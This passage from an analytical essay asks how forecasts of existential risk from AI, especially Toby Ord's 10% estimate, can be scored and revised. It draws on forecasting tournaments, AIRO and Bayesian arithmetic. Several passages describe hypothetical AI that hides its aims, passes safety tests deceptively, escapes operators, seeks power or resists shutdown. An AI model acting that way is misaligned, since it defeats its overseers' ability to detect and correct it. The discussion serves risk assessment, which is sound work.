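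Self-resolving markets, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed in 2023, apply a similar idea to people who forecast in sequence. Each trader sees the earlier predictions and adds a new one, and after each prediction the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organisers score the earlier traders against the final prediction as if it were the truth, because the final trader has seen all the earlier predictions and so should know more than anyone before them. The last few traders receive a flat payment whatever they predict.

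Under the model's assumptions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, so a trader cannot expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Such a market would be a useful way to combine what different people know about AI. But if it closed at 3%, a trader who had said 10% would lose money to one who had said 4%, and the loss would show only that later traders had disagreed. If all the traders shared a false belief about how AI systems will behave, the closing price would reflect that error.

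### Probabilities that fit together

Another approach needs only one forecaster, because someone whose probabilities contradict one another is making a mistake whatever happens to the world.

One way to see why is to treat the probabilities as prices for bets. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI and a 15% chance to extinction from AI. They should be willing to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar after any such catastrophe, and to buy, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar after extinction. They are then 5 cents down. If extinction occurs, the two payments cancel and they stay 5 cents down. After any other existential catastrophe they owe a further dollar. If nothing happens they still lose the 5 cents. (Collecting the dollar after extinction would be awkward, but the example concerns the consistency of the beliefs.)

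People also make mistakes when they combine yearly risks over a longer period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Adding the yearly figures gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low.

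Ord's 10% over a hundred years is about 0.1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A reader who accepts his figure but also thinks the risk is 0.5% every year has contradicted themselves, since 0.5% a year comes to about 39% over the century. But a reader could accept the 10% without contradiction while assigning almost no risk to the 2020s and nearly all of it to the decades after AGI arrives.

Conditional forecasts offer a further check, because an overall probability has to lie between the probabilities for the separate cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports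 that the same panel's median without either assumption was 5%, which lies between the two.

A stricter check is harder to interpret. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall 5% would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress. For a catastrophe by 2050, the panel's medians were 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress and 2% overall, which would imply only a 25% chance. On that assumption, one person could not consistently hold all these views, because the chance of rapid progress by 2030 cannot depend on which later date the question mentions. But the panel's medians might be inconsistent even if each expert's forecasts were consistent, because the three medians may come from three different experts, and some experts probably expected progress to be neither slow nor rapid.

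Ord's estimate passes the obvious coherence checks, but so would an estimate of 0.5% from someone who kept his 50% chance of AGI and put the chance of then losing control at 1%. These checks are good for catching careless forecasters, but the dispute about AI risk is mostly between people whose estimates are already coherent.

### How far a rational estimate should move

Consistency also applies to how a forecaster changes their mind. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Augenblick and Rabin worked out how much a rational person's credence should move on average as evidence comes in. They start from the rule that today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. Someone at 10% who expects new evidence to move them to 15% on average should already be at 15%.

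Let p be today's credence and P tomorrow's, which is still unknown. Measure a change of mind by its square, (P − p)², and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at either certainty. Because the average of P is p,

E[(P − p)²] = E[P²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[P(1 − P)]

On the left is the expected squared movement. On the right is the expected fall in uncertainty. The two are equal at every step, so their totals are equal too, and once the outcome is known the remaining uncertainty is zero. A rational forecaster's expected total movement is therefore the uncertainty they started with. For Ord, that is

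0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

This is also his expected Brier score, because a forecaster who stays at 10% until the outcome is known changes the forecast only once, to 0% or 100%, and the Brier score is the square of that change.

Actual totals can be very different from the average:

| How the credence moves | Total squared movement |
|---|---|
| Falls by one point every ten years until it reaches 0 | 0.001 |
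| Stays at 10%, then drops to 0 at the deadline | 0.01 |
| Rises to 30%, returns to 10%, then drops to 0 | 0.09 |
| Rises to 50% and returns to 10% twice, then drops to 0 | 0.65 |
| Stays at 10%, then jumps to 100% after a catastrophe | 0.81 |

Any of these could be the record of a perfectly rational person. The first two totals are small because someone who puts the risk at 10% expects a century without a catastrophe, and the rare catastrophe raises the average.

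Augenblick and Rabin point out that a rational person will rarely make many large changes and still remain uncertain. The fourth forecaster in the table therefore looks suspicious, but one record is weak evidence. For rational forecasters who start at 10%, total movement is never negative and averages 0.09, so at most 0.09/0.65, or about 14%, of them can have a total movement of 0.65 or more. That limit falls to 5% for a total of 1.8, the equivalent of five swings of 60 percentage points.

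The test can be applied before 2120. At any earlier date, the squared movement so far plus the remaining uncertainty should also average 0.09. Suppose new evidence is equally likely to raise Ord's 10% to 20% or to lower it to zero. The squared movement is 0.01 in both cases. The remaining uncertainty is 0.16 in the first case and zero in the second, so it averages 0.08, and the average sum is 0.09. But Ord would see only one of these cases, and neither a sum of 0.17 nor a sum of 0.01 would show that he had made a mistake.

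With many forecasters or many questions, the averages become informative, but people who forecast AI risk all read the same news. If a thousand of them doubled their estimates after the same announcement, researchers would have learned little more than from one. The test also examines only the revisions, so Ord, a sceptic who starts at 2% and a pessimist who starts at 50% can all pass. The sceptic should expect squared revisions that total 0.0196, and the pessimist should expect 0.25.

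### Records on questions that have resolved

Most people judge forecasters by their records, and the XPT was partly an attempt to find out whether records help in judging forecasts of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest mainly experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. The questions covered periods from the near future to 2100, so the organisers could later check whether those who did best on the early questions had given higher or lower estimates of the long-range risks.

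By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
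| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but this overstates the evidence because the rows aren't independent. All four depended on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved, so someone who misjudged that speed would have missed all four. The evidence is closer to what one or two surprises would provide.

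The experts did worse on some other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' estimate was further off. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

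Individual participants still failed to beat two crude formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. These formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about AI catastrophe from such records, because predicting no change would also look excellent until the catastrophe happened. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual.

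Forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-range risk, and this is the result that matters most for Ord. It means a critic cannot use the superforecasters' general skill to dismiss his 10%, and the AI experts' better results on AI benchmarks do not vindicate their higher figure for extinction. However, with only 38 questions and few participants, a weak relationship could have gone undetected. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

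The superforecasters' errors about AI do seem to be part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight on when AGI will arrive, the first half of Ord's calculation. It is a much weaker reason to give them less weight on the second half, whether humans would keep control, because none of these forecasters has a record on that question.

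### Forecasts over twenty-five years

A forecaster's record on questions that take three years to resolve might not carry over to questions that take a century, even in a familiar field. Good data on this are scarce because most old predictions are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Whether that was a good forecast depends on how large an error its makers expected, but the forecast did not include a probability.

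In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people for the probability that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance. The last outcomes were not known until 2022.

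Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists forecast more accurately than the others on nuclear weapons, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 respectively. The specialists also beat a formula that assumed no change over the longer periods, and one that used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders.

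The result therefore seems to refute sceptics who think all forecasting beyond a few years is worthless, but it offers limited support to Ord. Several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, and the forecasters knew what such programmes looked like. The study also gave them 21 candidate countries on each occasion, of which two or three became declared nuclear powers within 25 years. It was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues openly acknowledge its weaknesses.

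Among these weaknesses, the coarse answer scale is a particular problem here because the argument about Ord's estimate is largely about figures between zero and 10%. Forecasters had to choose from 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to write zero if they felt a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zeros, and the study could not distinguish someone who believed 2% from someone who believed one in a million.

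In 1997 the forecasters also gave a probability that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2097. The event and deadline are clear, and this will be one of the few century-long probability forecasts that anyone has scored, although it will provide only one outcome.

### From smaller harms to larger ones

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched in September 2026, uses four leading AI models to forecast a range of harms each week, from incidents with modest losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. Each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts.

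The models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. On 10 September 2026 their medians for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population were:

| By the end of | AI as the immediate cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| The next 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 differed, with Opus 5 at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%. The median estimates from the human experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had been 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, less than half of AIRO's figures. In an October column, Harford reported AIRO's figure for AI by 2050 as less than 5%, so either the forecast had already fallen or he was using a different version of the question.

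AIRO's 12.3% does not directly support Ord's 10%, because it uses much the same death threshold as the XPT, and that threshold does not match his event. AIRO's separate question about AI disempowering humanity is closer to what Ord had in mind.

There is some reason to take AI models' forecasts seriously, since one matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test. But a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, and AI models may have particular trouble forecasting AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one within a few months.

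The opposite error is also possible. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the early part of 50 simulated epidemics, while cases were growing exponentially, and asked for forecasts well past the point where a public-health measure would bring cases down. The more capable models did worse. They identified the exponential growth but extended it too far, so the top of their forecast range was much too high. When growth was linear before a similar drop, the more capable models did better.

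The same thing happened with real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. One model's forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s included a note that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its central estimate still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. The problem did not show up in scores for whether a quantity would pass a single threshold. AIRO's main questions are of that kind, so the result may not apply to them. But forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on whether rapid AI progress will continue or stop. Underestimating progress would probably make AIRO's figure too low, while extending a trend too far would make it too high, and nobody yet knows which error is larger.

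AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms may be more useful because people will be able to check them. Its thresholds count deaths, illness or economic damage, so either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses would reach the same level. Harford thinks people might learn something about larger risks from such losses. The human panel made a similar forecast. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Ord's critics and supporters could compare forecasts with events within ten years.

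Getting from there to a catastrophe requires an assumption about how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. Going from fifty deaths to 500 million takes seven tenfold increases. If each increase halves the probability, the experts' 62% falls to 62%/2^7, or about 0.5%, for 500 million deaths by 2050. If each increase instead cuts the probability to a third, the result is 62%/3^7, or about 0.03%. This modest change in the assumption lowers the result by a factor of 17. The panel's own 2% for a slightly larger catastrophe implies that the probability falls by less than half at each step.

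This kind of extrapolation works for asteroids because large ones are much like small ones, but AI disasters may differ more. The panel expected the smaller events to come mostly from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A long record of these could improve estimates of how often similar but larger events happen, but it would be a poor guide to the takeover Ord describes, in which a system hides its aims and avoids visible harm until people can no longer stop it.

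## What evidence could move the estimate before 2100

Nobody can grade Ord's estimate before the century is over, but anyone who holds it can revise it as evidence comes in. How far to revise it depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule is

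new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Ord's 10% estimate is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. An observation that is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, while one that is three times as probable if no catastrophe is coming would lower them to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. Lowering the estimate to the 2% that Ord called "not all that different" would take evidence about 5.4 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming.

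A startling demonstration may deserve no response at all, if it was just as likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

### Which way to expect to move

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that when a company releases a new AI model, many people who try it become more worried, including some who had fully expected models to get that good. He had seen this in himself as well as in others, and he asked why people who expected the progress had not already been more worried.

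The rule behind this complaint, which Augenblick and Rabin start from, is that a rational person's *average* expected change in confidence must be zero. People often overstate it as saying that such a person can never predict the direction of their next change of mind. Carlsmith gives a counterexample. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The average change is still zero, because a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point balances a 1% chance of falling by 99.

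Ord should expect his 10% estimate to fall eventually, because he thinks there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen. A slow decline over the century would not show that his estimate started too high.

The averaging rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. If Ord thought his estimate had a 60% chance of one day reaching 20%, those cases alone would contribute 12 percentage points to the average, which is more than his current 10%. In general, people should give at most a 1 in x chance that their estimate will ever reach x times its current value. For Ord, the chance of ever reaching 20% can be at most one half, and the chance of ever reaching 50% at most one fifth. A sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 1% chance to ever reaching Ord's 10%.

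Carlsmith suggests that people ask what they would believe after seeing the evidence they already expect. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, even if their instinct is to say 10%.

Joe Carlsmith found that his own estimate didn't match how worried he expected to be once advanced AI arrived. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. Together these implied that, if such systems were built, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate. He allows that new evidence may have justified some of the change,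 but thinks he may simply have been wrong, in which case he would rather say "oops" than defend an old number for consistency.

### The two factors

Ord's estimate is less prone to this mistake because he built it from the question Carlsmith recommends, which is how likely a loss of control is if AGI is developed. His answer was 20%, so his overall estimate should rise from 10% to 20% if AGI arrives and nothing else changes.

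Carlsmith gives an example with the same structure, credited to the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill everyone aboard, so the risk of death is 8%. The passengers should expect that risk to rise to 10% when no sign appears, even though they expect to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe can reasonably expect to become more worried before becoming less so.

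The table shows what Ord's total would be for different values of the two factors.

| Chance of AGI within the hundred years | 5% chance of losing control | 10.5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 10% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 10% | 19% | 47.5% | 90% |
| 100% | 5% | 10.5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |

If someone raises the chance of AGI from 50% to 95% and keeps Ord's 20% chance of losing control given AGI, the total rises to 19%. If they still estimate 10% overall, they have in effect cut the chance of losing control from 20% to about 10.5%. They may have good reasons, but they would need to be reasons for thinking a loss of control is only about half as likely as Ord did.

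The first factor, the chance that AGI arrives by 2120, can at most double Ord's estimate, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. News about the speed of AI progress can quickly bring it close to that limit, but such news is more informative about when AGI arrives than about whether it arrives by 2120. Ord's later remark to Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, for instance, is compatible with almost any value of the first factor. Only evidence about control could more than double the estimate. The first factor could lower the estimate by more than half, but only if people become confident that AGI will not arrive by 2120.

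The limit of a doubling holds only if the second factor stays fixed, and it might not. If AGI comes early, people will have less time to learn how to control it. Suppose Ord's 20% were an average of 30% for an early arrival and 10% for a late one. Evidence that made an early arrival 95% certain would then raise the total above 28%.

### The conditions Ord named in 2020

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be "a lot less worried" if advanced AI turned out not to be like an agent and nobody was able or willing to make it into one. His comparison between AI and a more intelligent species would then no longer hold. He added that a system that only answers questions is still an agent if it chooses each answer for its consequences, for example to get the highest expected rating for accuracy, and that many of the original problems remain. Ord would prefer a system that gives an answer because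 it is true.

Part of this condition has already failed. In 2023 people used programs called Auto-GPT and Chaos-GPT to make a language model pursue goals on its own. Carlsmith listed both among the developments that had made the danger feel less abstract to him. They were not dangerous, but they showed that people were willing to build agents.

The condition could still be met if people turned out to be *unable* to make systems that can carry out extended tasks. The evidence would be a long period in which systems answered very hard questions but kept failing at such tasks, despite determined and well-funded attempts to fix this. A few bad years for one method would not be enough. To address Ord's reservation, researchers would also have to find out how a system selects its answers, since one that selects for truth and one that selects for high ratings would usually give the same answers.

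Ord also expected near misses to alert people to the danger. An example would be a system that escaped its operators, gathered money or computing power, and did serious harm before they shut it down. The response would match his expectation only if it imposed a burden on someone, such as a delayed product or a rule that companies could not ignore.

Because Ord had already included this response in his 10%, seeing it happen should lower his estimate only a little. Its absence after a clear warning should raise the estimate by more. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from AI is 20% if people do not respond, and that Ord was 80% confident they would. For his total to be 10%, the risk with a response must be 7.5%:

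0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 6% + 4% = 10%

A strong response would then lower his estimate from 10% to 7.5%, and indifference would raise it to 20%. The near miss would also be evidence about how AI systems behave, so a frightening incident followed by a strong response could leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

### What quiet years show

Suppose instead that nothing dramatic happens. If the yearly risk is constant and adds up to 10% over a century, then after 30 safe years the risk over the remaining 70 is

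1 − 0.9^0.7 ≈ 7.1%

This fall happens only because fewer years are left; the yearly risk is the same as it was at the start.

People who are unsure of the yearly risk can also learn something from surviving, but very little when the risk is low. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about sending weapons to Ukraine, one in which each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike and one in which it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass without a strike should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability.

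The same holds for AI if the yearly risk is constant. If Ord thought the risk per century was equally likely to be 20% or zero, 30 safe years would lower his estimate to about 7.0%, compared with 7.1% for someone who was certain of the yearly risk.

The danger Ord describes comes with AGI, so a constant risk is a poor model of his argument. Safe years before AGI give no direct evidence about whether humans could control it. They can only lower the chance that AGI arrives within the hundred years. If the 50% chance of AGI is spread evenly over that period, then after 30 years without it, the chance of AGI in the remaining 70 is 35/85, or about 41%. Multiplying this by the 20% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives gives a total of 8.2%. If AGI arrived the next day, the estimate would rise to 20%.

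After that, safe years would be much more informative. Carlsmith compares this to a long car trip that might still be cancelled. The chance of an accident today rises as departure approaches, then falls with every mile driven. Suppose any loss of control would happen within ten years of AGI, with the risk spread evenly over those years. The middle column below shows how the second factor would fall if any loss of control were obvious to everyone immediately. The last column assumes half of all such losses would stay hidden throughout the ten years.

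| Apparently safe years since AGI | If every loss of control is visible | If half stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 11% | 16% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% |

The 11% that remains after ten years in the last column is the chance that humans have already lost control without knowing it. Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so in that case it would already have happened. More quiet years would not remove the 11% unless hidden losses of control tended to come to light. People would have to look for them, perhaps by overruling important AI systems and checking whether the systems complied.

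Carlsmith also criticises people who count empirical evidence only when it supports concern. In 2018 he overheard a worried researcher say that he, the researcher, would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. If a warning sign would raise someone's estimate, its absence has to lower it, at least slightly. A person who expects AI systems to seem harmless until they take over can stay worried through a quiet period, but cannot then treat every reported misbehaviour as strong confirmation.

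### Looking for questions that would settle the argument

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to identify in advance which observations should change each side's mind. Its adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI risk and sceptics ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in detail.

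The organisers chose the 22 participants for their strong disagreement. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two experts. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. The organisers found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

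The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, the kind of awakening Ord had predicted.

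Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Ord's first factor, the chance of powerful AI, does not seem to explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its figure for powerful AI gives a rough second factor of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. The worried group's figure is close to Ord's 20%, although the study defined catastrophe more narrowly than he did. Some sceptics thought that such AI would still lack important physical abilities, or leave a long tail of tasks to humans, so part of the dispute is about how much power AI would have.

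Participants then searched for cruxes, which here meant questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates the most. At least half the people in each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle who simply told them whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate that strength with two sets of numbers:

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
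|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.4% |

The worried participant's event is good news, as a breakthrough in alignment might be, and the sceptic's is bad news. Someone at Ord's 10% who interpreted the worried participant's event in the same way would move to about 2% if it happened and about 12% if it did not. The drop to 2% would be large, but the event is unlikely.

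Each of these questions was useful to only one side. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many individual abilities were weak cruxes. One of the more informative questions was whether a participant's peers would change their minds, either because people defer to their peers or because they expect them to have noticed something new.

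The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to such a demonstration. If there was no such finding, the worried group would be somewhat reassured, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. For the median pair of opponents, however, the organisers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

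The averaging rule makes large expected convergence hard to find, so the figure is less of a failure than it sounds. If two people agree on how likely an event is, neither person's estimate is expected to change when they learn whether it happens, so the expected difference between their estimates stays the same. A question can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

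Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and thinks evaluators are 80% likely to make a dangerous finding. The finding would raise their estimate to 23%, and its absence would lower it to 8%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% thinks the finding is 10% likely, and would move to 1% with it or 0.02% without it. If evaluators make the finding, the gap between the two grows from about 20 points to 22, because the worried person's estimate rises by more than the sceptic's. If they do not, the gap shrinks to about 8 points. The worried person therefore expects a gap of about 19 points, and the sceptic expects one of about 9.

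The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a single question could be expected to settle much of the disagreement, people would already disagree less. Several cruxes together might settle more than 5% of it, but their effects cannot simply be added up. If METR finds power-seeking behaviour, other warning signs will probably appear too, and the participants did not estimate how strongly these are correlated.

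The groups' forecasts were closer over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a median 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI and the worried group 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population through misaligned AI, and human well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. So part of the groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about how soon the danger will arrive, which matters a great deal to an estimate that stops at 2100 or 2120.

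The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the sceptics' resistance was strong evidence against the worried group's case, because a long argument that cannot persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That is a fair reason for Ord to lower his second factor somewhat. But the superforecasters earned their records on questions where slow change is usually the right assumption, so their resistance is weaker evidence about an event that would break that pattern.

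### Evidence that may come too late

Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, when people will learn which side better understood the AI of that year. The organisers leave open whether this should change anyone's estimate for 2100. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) doubts that such evidence can settle the matter in time. He thinks people cannot expect to resolve the most basic disagreements "until it's too late to change course". Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without claiming precision.

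He had explained why in June 2026 to Tom Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All the evidence that AI companies have about their safety methods comes from systems that are still below human level in important respects.
2. Systems may behave differently once they are more capable than the people supervising them. Irving calls this a "phase shift".
3. Experiments on today's systems therefore cannot show whether the methods will keep working.
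4. When an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again. A serious enough failure of alignment may leave them no second attempt.

Irving said he and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, had disagreed about the second step since about 2018. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving is more doubtful, partly because of Sparrow, a project he worked on at DeepMind. The team's model answered factual questions and had become fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racism when answering questions but readily wrote racist poems.

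The Sparrow story supports Irving's doubts about generalisation, but it also counts against the strongest version of his argument. He learned something from a weak system's harmless failure that he now applies to much stronger systems. If a poem can be evidence about superintelligence, so can the larger failures that are likely to come first. Irving accepts some of this. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, plans small experiments and mathematical models that imitate conditions above human level, and he thinks even proof that a safety method cannot work would be valuable.

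Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He thinks people should expect clues and search hard for them, but he also sees a real risk that things will look fairly fine just before they go very wrong.

A failed safety test can change the estimate much more than a passed one. Suppose a system that would later seize control passes a test 90% of the time, because it is too weak to misbehave or has reasons to hide its aims, while a safe system passes 95% of the time. A pass lowers an estimate of 10% only to 9.5%, but a failure raises it to 18%. Further passes would add little evidence if the system keeps passing for the same reason. An honest tester could therefore see years of good results and be only slightly less worried, which is close to what Irving fears.

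What we can learn from a failure also depends on how developers respond. If they find the cause and show that the fix works on new problems, the estimate should come down again. If they only train the model until it passes that test, later passes will be weaker evidence than earlier ones, because a system that had learned to hide the behaviour would pass too.

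## How Ord has treated the number since 2020

Ord does not appear to have published a new figure for AI in the more than six years since his original estimate. In a July 2021 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How can we save the world?*, he repeated his best guess of about one in six for all existential risks over the next hundred years. He added that humanity could expect to last only about six centuries if the risk stayed that high. Since then he has said much more about whether the risks have risen or fallen than about the size of the changes.

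### The talk of February 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an effective altruism conference on 4 February 2024, Ord reviewed changes in the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI since he finished *The Precipice*. He acknowledged that his audience was probably wondering about his new numbers, but he gave none. He said the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far". In his view, the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while pandemics and AI had seen many changes but no clear overall movement in risk.

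Ord pointed out that an estimate can fall because people have made the world safer or because they have learned that it was safer all along. The estimate of climate risk had fallen for both reasons. People had kept emissions below the worst path that scientists had considered. Scientists had also narrowed their likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming look less likely.

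The first of Ord's three reasons for his verdict on AI was that the technology had changed. When he wrote the book, the leading work towards AGI focused on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which learned by reinforcement to beat opponents however hard they resisted. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn mostly by predicting text and are not inherently agents. Ord said the book's main scenario, which he credited to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, therefore did not directly apply. He still expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, but they did not have to. A company might therefore first build a safe AGI that was not an agent and use it to make agents safer, or governments might ban advanced agents and allow other AI systems.

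Language models had also been trained on about a trillion words of human writing, including a great deal of fiction in which people judge one another's behaviour. This removes one part of the argument in Ord's book, that nobody knew how to get anything as complicated as human values into a machine. In the talk he said that the challenge was now to make AI systems care about ethics, rather than to give them enough information about it. The rest of the argument is unaffected, because a system can describe human values well and still pursue something else.

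Ord thought that learning from human text might also slow progress near the human level, since training a model to predict human writing does not reward it for writing anything better. But language models need so much computing power that AI labs had come to depend on large companies, which wanted products quickly.

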